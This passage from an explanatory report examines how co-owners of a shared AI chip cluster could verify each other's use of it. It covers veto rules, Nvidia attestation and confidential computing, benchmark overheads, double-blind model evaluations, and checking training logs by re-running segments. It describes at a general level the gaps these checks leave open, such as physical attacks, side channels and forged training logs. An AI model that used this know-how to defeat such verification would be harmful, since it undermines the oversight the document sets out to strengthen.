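If every partner must sign each update and the old rules expire after three months, one partner could threaten to shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current rules while talks continue, but they acknowledge that this works poorly in a small group. In a cluster with three owners, a majority is two, so Breland and Corvia could together withhold the extension and make demands of Arden. Requiring only one signature would solve that problem but create a way to evade new rules.

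Another remedy is to have the chips fall back on permanent basic rules when an update expires. Small computations and models already approved as safe could continue, while large new training runs would have to wait. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights, but expect the approach to be too difficult for early versions. They also note that some people may welcome the veto, because AI development would then proceed only with the consent of all the major parties.

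The original Intelsat dealt with deadlock by lowering the voting threshold for some decisions after a deadline. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed partners with another 12.5 per cent for important decisions. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with the United States, the European members could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. Forethought's AGI plan has no such deadline and relies on the American majority to pass ordinary decisions.

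The danger of abuse is greatest where someone can switch off another party's chips. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that puts this power in one place. Aarne and Petrie reply that several major states could share it. If a licence from any one of them were enough to keep a chip running, they could disable the chip only if they all agreed. Aarne and Petrie would put the hardware only in specialised AI chips, not personal devices. Where the guards are used only for verification, the user knows what is being verified and can refuse, although a co-owner's refusal would presumably arouse suspicion.

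Aarne and Petrie themselves think major states might reject enforced rules because enforcement could fail one-sidedly. If one state found a way around the guards and then vetoed every repair, its rivals would remain bound by rules that it could ignore. They therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most circumstances, because a state that detects a breach can respond immediately.

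They support this with a simple model of two rivals, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement first if

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning an AI race, *c* the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so an agreement could survive only if the other side noticed the breach before the violator had gained much of a lead.

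## Attestation and confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips

Co-owners can already buy AI chips that sign statements about their identity, settings and software, a feature called attestation, although nobody has built FlexHEG's guard processor in full. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, introduced attestation with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell. These chips also offer confidential computing, which runs a workload in a protected part of the chip, called the secure enclave, that the machine's operator cannot read.

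Nvidia markets these features to companies that process patient records or run valuable models on machines they do not control. Breland is in the same position when it trains its weather model on Arden's territory, and it wants evidence about the machine before it hands over anything secret.

### From a factory key to a decryption key

Suppose Breland has encrypted its training data, stored it on Arden's disks and kept the decryption key on a server at home. The server should release the key only to a genuine Nvidia chip that is in protected mode and attached to a computer running Breland's software.

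Nvidia burns a different private signing key into each chip at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host system never have access to the key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips. The key and the circuits that guard it are called the chip's root of trust, because anyone who relies on what the chip signs has to trust them.

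At start-up, the chip loads its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and runs it only if Nvidia has signed it. The chip also measures the firmware by calculating a hash of each piece. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the next steps by intercepting communications between Nvidia's software and an H100. The chip combines its factory secret with some of the measurements to create a second pair of keys for signing reports, and uses the factory key to certify the new public key. Different firmware would produce a different reporting key.

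Breland's server now sends a random number it has never used before. The chip must include this number in its report, so an old report cannot pass for a new one. The report also contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Other entries identify the versions of the firmware and the driver, which is the program the computer uses to control the chip. The chip then signs the whole report.

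The server, acting as verifier, first checks a chain of five certificates that links the reporting key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others. If the chain and the report's signature are valid, the server downloads Nvidia's reference values, the hashes expected for these firmware and driver versions, and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a separate platform for confidential AI, describes much the same sequence.

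An ordinary processor always directs an AI chip's work, so Breland needs a report from the processor as well. This report contains hashes of the software that the processor's protected environment loaded at start-up. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a procedure in which a key broker (here Breland's server) has both reports checked against its policy and, if they pass, sends the decryption key into the protected environment. Breland's data become readable only in that part of Arden's machines.

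If a check fails, the server withholds the key and Arden has only encrypted files. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, treats this power to grant or withhold something as essential. Reports that are logged but never read have no effect on security.

### How the workload stays hidden from the operator

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can prevent this by running confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the processor encrypts a confidential one's memory with a key that the administrator's software never receives. Breland's training program would run inside one. Arden's technicians could start and stop it, but copying its memory would give them only encrypted data.

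The AI chip cannot calculate with encrypted data, so it keeps readable copies in a protected region of its own memory, behind a firewall that blocks access from the rest of the machine. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million control addresses on an H100. Turning the protection on cut the share that returned a non-zero value from 7.94 per cent to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 addresses. Nvidia has not published what those addresses do, and Gu and colleagues called on it to explain why they need to stay open.

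Data also travel between the processor and the AI chip through parts of the machine that Arden controls. At start-up, the processor and chip set up temporary keys. The sender encrypts each message and puts it in shared memory, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. The receiver can also detect whether anyone has altered a message or resent an old one. When Breland's job ends, the system destroys the keys and wipes the chip's protected memory.

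A large model needs many AI chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a Hopper machine can assign eight chips to one confidential virtual machine but leaves the links between them unencrypted. A Blackwell machine can also assign up to eight chips this way, and it encrypts the links between them.

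Nvidia's *Release Notes* also require that all the AI chips in a machine be in protected mode, and that a job using several of them run in a single virtual machine that has all the machine's chips. Arden and Breland therefore could not split an eight-chip machine between two multi-chip jobs. They would have to take turns, which would make it easier to establish whose job the machine was running.

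### Slowdowns on one machine and across a cluster

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much encryption slows a machine with eight B200 chips. Both work for the company Confidential.ai. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing and changed nothing else. The table gives the loss in output per second for answering requests and the extra time per step for training.

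| Workload | Chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering requests, adapted software | 1 | under 1% |
| Answering requests at length with a large model | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | about 3% |
| Answering requests briefly with that model | 8 | 14% |
| Training a model that activates only some of its parts at a time | 8 | 11% |
| Training a conventional model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
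| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

Confidential computing hardly slows the calculations. Most of the delay on a single chip comes from the commands that the processor sends, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 separate commands for each step in generating text, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.51. Bundling the commands and rearranging one recurring copy operation avoids nearly all of this delay.

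Training suffers more from the encrypted links between chips, which lose roughly 10 to 18 per cent of their capacity. Better software cannot restore that capacity. The slowdown is worst with 8-bit numbers because the calculations finish sooner, so communication takes up a larger share of each step.

In Nvidia's own tests of the newer B300 chips, which covered only inference, confidential computing reduced performance by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. The company advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but the loss was 2 per cent or less in only two of the 14 settings it tested.

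If Breland's March run would take 500,000 chip-hours without protection, a 13 per cent slowdown would add 65,000, nearly two thirds of the 100,000 chip-hours missing from the earlier example. To balance their chip-hours, the owners would have to know which jobs ran in protected mode.

None of these measurements covers more than eight chips, whereas the cluster in Arden would contain 1,250 eight-chip machines. Protected mode blocks the direct route by which AI chips in different machines normally exchange data, so the data has to go through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, which could matter more than anything in the table for a training run on thousands of chips. They expect a new industry standard to allow the direct route within the protected environment, but their machine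 did not yet support it.

Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protected environment from one machine to a rack, which, according to Nvidia, holds 72 AI chips and 36 processors. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that the rack would encrypt the links between its parts and that shipments would start in the fall. Shipments were already beginning in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises "near-unencrypted performance" at this scale, but its May announcement included no measurements.

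Arden's 10,000 chips would fill 139 such racks. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk on the company's solution for several machines and the difficulty of attesting dozens of chips, processors and switches as one system. They listed problems that the industry still has to solve together: makers implement the standards inconsistently, the standards for attestation policies have gaps, and verifiers need a way to confirm that separately attested parts belong to the same system.

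A large cluster would also produce more false alarms. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one mistaken attestation failure can condemn hardware worth millions. If one check in 1,000 failed by mistake, starting all of Arden's chips would produce about ten false alarms, and a suspicious partner could mistake each one for tampering.

### What the partners still cannot tell

If the check succeeds, Breland knows that a particular genuine chip, in protected mode, loaded a particular version of Nvidia's software, and that the processor beside it loaded Breland's own software. This largely answers one of the co-owners' four questions, whether their secrets stayed safe. Arden and Corvia want to know what Breland ran, which model came out and whether anyone used other chips, but the attestation reports help much less with those questions.

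Breland could share its attestation reports, and its partners could confirm the hash of the training software. But a general training program can run with different data and settings, so the program that trained a weather model in March could train a very different model in April without its hash changing. The reports also describe only the start of a job. Nvidia calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event", so the reports would not cover the weights produced four weeks later.

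Linking a model to a run would require the hardware or the software inside the enclave to keep a record of the work. Baker and colleagues imagine chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, and think this could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any of their other five layers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that hardware could produce trustworthy figures for the size of a workload or the hours it ran.

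Neither group describes a finished system. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to establish which code ran, and where the model and data were, when the prover may have tried to hide this information.

Undeclared use is even harder to detect. Each report covers one chip, and every chip has its own key, so the owners could register all 10,000 chips and demand a report from each. But this would reveal nothing about unregistered chips, and a report made in the morning would not show what a chip did in the afternoon. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between chips could help show which ones worked together on a run, which could support or contradict a claim about the run's size.

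Protected mode also removes some evidence that the partners might have used. Counters inside the chips can help estimate a workload's size, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables them in full protected mode because they could reveal what a confidential program is doing. (A separate developer mode leaves them on.) The loss may be modest, since Ansari considers the existing counters weak evidence against a determined adversary. Still, Arden is one of Breland's inspectors as well as its host, so hiding the workload from the host also hides it from an inspector. Arden would have to rely on what it can measure from outside, such as power use and network traffic.

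Enclaves can also help with inspection by letting a partner test a finished model without reading its weights, which researchers have already tried. Such a test would show what the model does, but the partner would still need a record of the training to link the model to the March run.

### Physical access, leaks and the maker's government

Nvidia publishes a list of what its protection does not cover, and several items matter more when a cluster's owners are states than when they are companies. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records the traffic between the processor and the AI chip, but not against sophisticated ones. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones.

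Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern chip to get at its data is difficult and often destroys the chip. That may deter a cloud company, but Arden's partners could not count on it to deter Arden's government, which would have laboratories, plenty of time and 10,000 chips on its own territory. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection able to withstand state-level attackers needs further research. Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of requiring hardware that nobody can open. On a shared site, someone would still have to examine the chips regularly and guard them between examinations.

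The threat model also leaves out side channels, indirect clues such as timing that let an observer infer what a protected program is doing. Researchers have published attacks on the protected modes of Intel's and AMD's processors, and Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how the H100 exchanges data with the processor and reported them to Nvidia. Fixing such flaws often requires new firmware, so co-owners would have to agree on how soon everyone must install it and when a report showing the old version starts to count as a failure.

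The protection also doesn't cover harmful code inside the enclave. Suppose Arden and Breland pooled their data to train a joint model, and Breland supplied a program that leaked Arden's share. Attestation would correctly confirm that this exact program had loaded, but it wouldn't detect the leak. The same applies to a program that has an accidental flaw or writes confidential inputs to an ordinary log. The protection also doesn't help if someone corrupts the administrator who decides which machines receive keys, so each owner has a reason to run its own key server. Arden could still switch the machines off, because Nvidia trusts the operator to keep them available.

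Attestation depends on trusting Nvidia, which installs the factory keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. The processor's report adds a second manufacturer, Intel or AMD, but all three companies are subject to US law. If Corvia were a rival of the United States, it would have to trust that the US government had never compelled any of them to assist it. Baker and colleagues give untrusted suppliers as an example of the "severe security challenges" facing verification that relies on features built into the chip.

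Outsiders have trouble checking Nvidia's work because most of the parts that matter for confidential computing are closed, although the company has released the source code of some drivers and attestation tools. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, could not determine which of two small controllers inside the chip produces the attestation report. A talk about the technology had named one, and Nvidia's patents named the other. They considered the difference unimportant for security because both controllers are inside the protected boundary, but three governments would probably want a better description of the device their agreement depends on.

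Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design. They also call for open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection, which the makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt. Cankaya and colleagues instead try to do without a shared trusted processor.

### Huawei and the missing link to source code

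Even if a chip and its maker can be trusted, the chip reports only hashes, which don't show what the software does. Britain faced this problem with telecoms equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Inspectors at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre examined products that British networks used. The centre belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. Huawei paid for it, but its staff were security experts independent of the company, and the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board that oversaw it, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

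Inspectors can read source code, but a device runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. Attestation takes the hash of the binary. To check that the binary matches the source code they have read, inspectors compile the code themselves and compare the result with the file on the device. This comparison is straightforward only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. If the compiler inserts the current time, for example, two builds of the same code will have different hashes.

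The Huawei centre had trouble with this step. Capacity Media reports that the inspectors studied four products in depth and could not reproduce the builds, because the code changed during and after development. As a result, they could not be sure that the equipment in British networks ran the source code they had been given to read.

In March 2019, the oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Poor engineering was enough to frustrate the inspectors. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) noted progress on matching binaries to source code but found no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality during 2020.

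Huawei may not have been unusual in lacking this match. A post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, quotes the board's view that a modern development process would normally provide it as a side effect, but replies that real operating systems and firmware seldom achieve it.

On the shared cluster, Breland's partners would need to confirm that its training software was built from source code that someone they trust had read. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* assumes that business partners can usually agree on signed files and measured builds without unrestricted access to each other's code, but it allows that some cases call for a source review, an outside audit or evidence of reproducible builds. Three states that suspect each other would surely be such a case. Breland might be more willing to show its code to an auditor than to a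 partner's engineers, provided all three states trusted the auditor.

Nvidia's firmware is harder to verify because the owners do not control it. When a report matches the reference values, it shows that the chip loaded what Nvidia released, but the owners have to trust Nvidia about what that software does. The Trusted Computing Group says that any software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. It suggests that a maker pay for one thorough audit that all its customers can rely on, or publish its binaries along with a log that nobody can alter afterwards. A log would stop an operator from secretly replacing the software, though it would not guarantee that anyone had examined it.

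Co-owners could make their order for 10,000 chips conditional on access to the firmware's source code and on reproducible builds. This is unlikely to produce quick results. Huawei had a strong commercial reason to satisfy the British inspectors, but the centre was still working on the match when its oversight board published its 2021 report.

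## Trials of joint model testing on protected hardware

A secure enclave can run one party's secret test on another party's secret model. Developers do not want to give their model's weights to an examiner. Examiners want to keep their test from the developer because the questions could end up in the training data of later models, even by accident, and good scores would then mean little. If both send their files to the same enclave, the test can run there and only the result has to come out. Several groups have tried this since 2024.

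### The OpenMined pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran a small trial with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

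The trial used no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave was an H100 GPU with an AMD processor in protected mode, rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud so that neither party operated the machine. Each party also had a server running OpenMined's program, PySyft. Each server held that party's real file and a mock version in the same format with invented contents.

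A researcher could write the test code using only the mock files. The researcher then submitted it with rules on which inputs the code could use, who would receive the output and when the code could run. Staff on each side read the code and the rules, could check the enclave's attestation, and signed their approval. The servers sent the real files, encrypted, to the enclave only after both sides had signed. The enclave ran the model, returned the output to the researcher and shut down. Both parties could read a log of every action in the project.

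All this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the output took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues wanted to measure this procedure, not GPT-2's knowledge of biology, and they report no score.

GPT-2 is far smaller than a frontier model. Even its largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warned that a test spread over many chips might leak information through the timing of communication between the chips. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described the method as proven only on a small language model and called for "significant efficiency improvements"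 before anyone could use it on frontier systems.

### A secret model and secret questions

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outside examiners had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, supplied questions it had kept in reserve so that no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the test, decrypted the answers and judged them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,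 Google could not see the questions or answers, and the examiners could not see the model's weights.

*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), gives no scores but explains a problem that the 2024 pilot avoided because both sides had read all the code. A developer's code for running a model may be a trade secret, and an examiner who can't read it can't be sure that the code won't copy the questions and send them out.

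The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. PySyft's companion software checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere, so the other side knows that the hidden code can't leak its files, though it doesn't know what the code calculates. This would suit Breland, which might want to hide its training method from Arden and Corvia while assuring them that the program could not leak their data.

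But the solution did not fully work for Gemini. The model depends on both public components and Google's own, and replacing Google's was too much work for a pilot, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither read nor check against the list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build includes a private signing key. The British inspectors of Huawei's equipment had faced a similar problem.

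The choice of machine was another weakness. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude against them. The test ran on an H100 in the cloud of Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions, and Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Arden would be in Google's position if its partners brought secret tests to the shared cluster and relied on an attestation service that Arden ran. Breland and Corvia could reduce the risk by verifying the chip's report themselves, which the design allows in principle.

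Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, as they had been in 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, has arranged to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and plans to use what it learns when drafting voluntary standards.

### Testing a much larger model

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but the largest models need more than one. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a feasibility test on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, some 500 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the test on eight Nvidia H200 chips in protected mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave, so this is a vendor's account. The test did not involve a developer and an examiner with secrets to keep from each other.

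Pour Demain used a tool that records a model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer. Some faults are visible only in these values. Protected mode slowed this work by about 33 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent when GLM-5.1 was only answering requests. The slowdown was larger with the tool because it makes the processor send every command separately across the encrypted link to the chip, whereas the processor normally replays a recorded sequence of commands for each step. Asad and Grunseid had traced most of the delay on a single Blackwell chip to the same kind of traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could use recorded commands for the parts of the model it is not examining.

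A slowdown of a third is tolerable for an occasional test. The remaining difficulty is testing models too large for one machine, and Trask and colleagues name tests across many machines as their next goal.

### Tying a score to one set of weights

Even a perfectly secret test is of little use if the developer can submit a harmless model and then use a different one. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure that links a test score to the model that produced it, and built a prototype at the University of Cambridge.

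The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, which includes a public key, and use this key to encrypt the files they send. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps the model's code and the auditor's code from interfering with the rest of the system. It hashes the weights, and separately hashes the test code and questions. Finally, it signs a statement containing the hashes, the result and the identity of the enclave's software, and publishes the statement in a public log.

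Anyone who later receives a file of weights can calculate its hash and look for it in the log. When a user sends the model a request, another enclave loads the weights, checks their hash against the log and stops if the hashes differ. The user receives the answer with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on an Amazon enclave that had an ordinary processor but no AI chip. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). Schnabl and colleagues repeated the tests outside the enclave for comparison.

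| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| AI chip without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the AI chip and was about 110 times slower. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles that, so most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected AI chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times, and the later measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest it could be far lower.

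To fit the model into the enclave's memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed its weights to 4-bit numbers, so the signed score applied to the compressed copy rather than the original. In their design, an enclave also performs the compression and signs a statement linking the two files. This proves that the compressed file came from the original, but the original may still behave differently. On MMLU, the uncompressed model scored 7.5 percentage points higher, partly because its weights were more precise and partly because it could take in longer texts.

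A party can trust the signed result only if it trusts the enclave's maker. Schnabl and colleagues therefore suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the maker it trusts. Arden, Breland and Corvia might like this idea, but it puts the weights and the questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose them.

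### What a signed score leaves open

Suppose Breland's weather model passes a safety test, and the hash in the signed result matches the one Breland gave its partners on 31 March. The partners then know that the enclave tested the file Breland had committed to, but not whether the March run produced it, because an enclave that receives finished weights has no information about the data, code or chips used to produce them.

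The partners also cannot tell from the hash how many copies of the model exist. A report from an enclave in Arden would not show a copy on a disk in Breland. Schnabl and colleagues' design protects users who insist on a signed answer, but it can't prevent the owner from running the same weights elsewhere without signatures. If Breland trained the model a little further, the new version would have a different hash and the old score would not formally apply to it, even if the two behaved almost identically. Partners who wanted assurance about every version would have to agree on when Breland must repeat the test.

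In Baker and colleagues' framework, these trials are mainly relevant to subgoal 1.B, verifying whether a declared model has the required properties. They contribute only the identity of the tested file to subgoal 1.A, and they do not help find undeclared work.

### From one test to a whole cluster

AVERI and Google wanted the same job to run, and either could have stopped it by withholding its own files. Neither needed to know what the other chips in Google's cloud were doing. The owners of the cluster in Arden have a harder task. Breland's partners may never see or approve the code of its March run. They also care about what all 10,000 chips do in every hour of the month, including hours with no declared workload. If they become suspicious, withholding their files isn't enough, because they have already paid for the machines and Arden can continue to use them.

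People would also have more work to do. In the OpenMined pilot, they needed almost 27 minutes to agree on one tiny job. If the three owners reviewed 1,000 jobs a month at that pace, each would spend about 450 hours a month, the work of nearly three full-time employees. Real training programs are also much longer than the pilot's test code. Owners would presumably approve standard programs once and closely review only unusual ones. They would then need a way to confirm that the programs that ran were the standard ones.

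Researchers are therefore studying enclaves alongside other methods. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop in San Francisco on how outsiders could verify the safety and security of AI systems during development and deployment. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputing declared work, physical sensors and formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified.

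A project announced in 2026 will try several of these methods together on machines in daily use. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan to equip two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that the company does not name. The testbed will examine three claims:

- where the computing takes place, based on an identity anchored in the server's hardware
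- how the chips are used, based on a comparison of a signed list of jobs with measurements
- which model the chips have loaded, based on attestation

An added circuit board will start before the rest of the server, check the firmware of its components and sign measurements of power use. A programmable network card will record data about the traffic but not its contents. Another device inside the cluster will compare these signals with the declared jobs and issue a receipt linked to the previous one, so that nobody can remove a receipt unnoticed.

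Lucid Computing builds and repairs the system, and the institute attacks it. The institute writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance, and the two will agree on rules for publication before testing begins. Lucid promises to publish the results, including failures, which matters because it is developing some of the products under test. The roles also resemble those in a real dispute between co-owners, since the attacker operates the site and has the access that Arden would have.

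The company wants to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent, detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any network traffic above an approved limit, and fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. The 10 per cent target would be loose for a shared cluster, because if the estimates for all 10,000 chips in Arden were 10 per cent too low, they would miss as much work as 1,000 chips can do.

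Lucid published the plan at the start of the 18-month project, which will not end before mid-2027, so the plan contains no results. The company says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Lucid does not yet have a way to extend the method from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest parts would be the number of added devices and checking that each is correctly installed. The system also can't detect work on chips that lack the added equipment.

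## Checking a training log by re-running it or by cryptographic proof

A signed test score identifies a file of weights but doesn't show where the weights came from. To check that Breland's weather model came from its March run, Arden and Corvia need a training log, which records the data, code, settings and checkpoints needed to repeat the run. They have to check the log without reading it, because it contains everything Breland wants to keep secret.

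The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a scheme in three parts. Every AI chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. The chip's owner would keep a log of each training run that accounts for those hashes. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can examine a random sample. The training log can also work without the other two parts, and Baker and colleagues include it among their methods, as do Scher and Thiergart.

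### What Breland would record

Shavit's log has three components: the code and settings, the training data, and a series of checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a starting number from which a program generates all its "random" choices. The data is divided into batches in the order the run used them. Most training programs keep a running average of recent adjustments to the weights, and each checkpoint has to include it because the next adjustment depends on it.

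Suppose Breland's run adjusted the weights 200,000 times and saved a checkpoint after every 20 adjustments. The checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments. If each checkpoint takes up 100 gigabytes, Breland has to store a petabyte until its partners have finished checking.

Breland gives its partners only hashes. It should send the hashes of the settings and data before training starts, so that it can't choose the data afterwards to fit the resulting weights. Shavit notes that committing to the data in advance is hard for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and generates part of its training data during the run. He also proposes that every run start from weights that an agreed random-number program generates from a short seed, so that the partners can confirm that the run started from scratch.

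Once the partners accept the log, they can run other programs on it. They could count the operations, search the data for forbidden material such as code for cyberattacks, calculate what fraction of the run used reinforcement learning, or test the final model. Arden and Corvia might only want to know whether the data were weather observations.

### One segment, from checkpoint to checkpoint

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the partners repeat only a few segments. For example, they might pick segment 4,217, which starts after adjustment 84,320 and ends after adjustment 84,340.

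Breland brings the two checkpoints, the 20 batches of data between them and the training code to a small cluster that all three states trust. The cluster has no outside connections and keeps no data after the job. It checks the files against the hashes that Arden and Corvia already hold, loads the first checkpoint, trains on the 20 batches, and produces its own version of the second checkpoint.

The last step is to measure how far apart the two versions are. If *W* is Breland's list of weights and *W*′ the recomputed list, the segment passes when

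‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*

The left side is the ordinary distance between two points, with one coordinate for each weight, and *ε* is a small tolerance. For a model with three weights, Breland might have declared (0.512, −0.204, 1.330) and the cluster might get (0.512, −0.203, 1.331). The distance is √(0² + 0.001² + 0.001²), or about 0.0014, which would pass if *ε* were 0.005. The cluster reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure starts an investigation but doesn't count as proof of cheating.

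Each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ends, so the segments form a chain from the random starting weights to the finished weights. The hash of the last checkpoint should match the one in the signed safety test.

Under Shavit's definition, a reliable test of a training log should accept an honest log almost every time. The test is "*J*-efficient" if it takes at most *J* hours, and "*F*-hard" if nobody can take less than *F* hours to produce a false log that has more than a small probability of passing. *F* should be as large as possible, because a state might spend more on forging a log than it spent on the training.

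No published test has been shown to meet this standard. Re-execution comes from earlier research called Proof-of-Learning, which dealt with the easier problem of someone who has only the finished weights and falsely claims to have trained them. Researchers have published attacks that defeat it even in that easier case. Shavit thought verifiers might keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, since the trainer has to hand over its hashes before it knows what they will look for. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged data and code as an open problem.

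### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the partners check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and the forgery goes undetected only if all *n* checks miss. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so 300 would also be enough for a run ten times as long, provided the same fraction was false.

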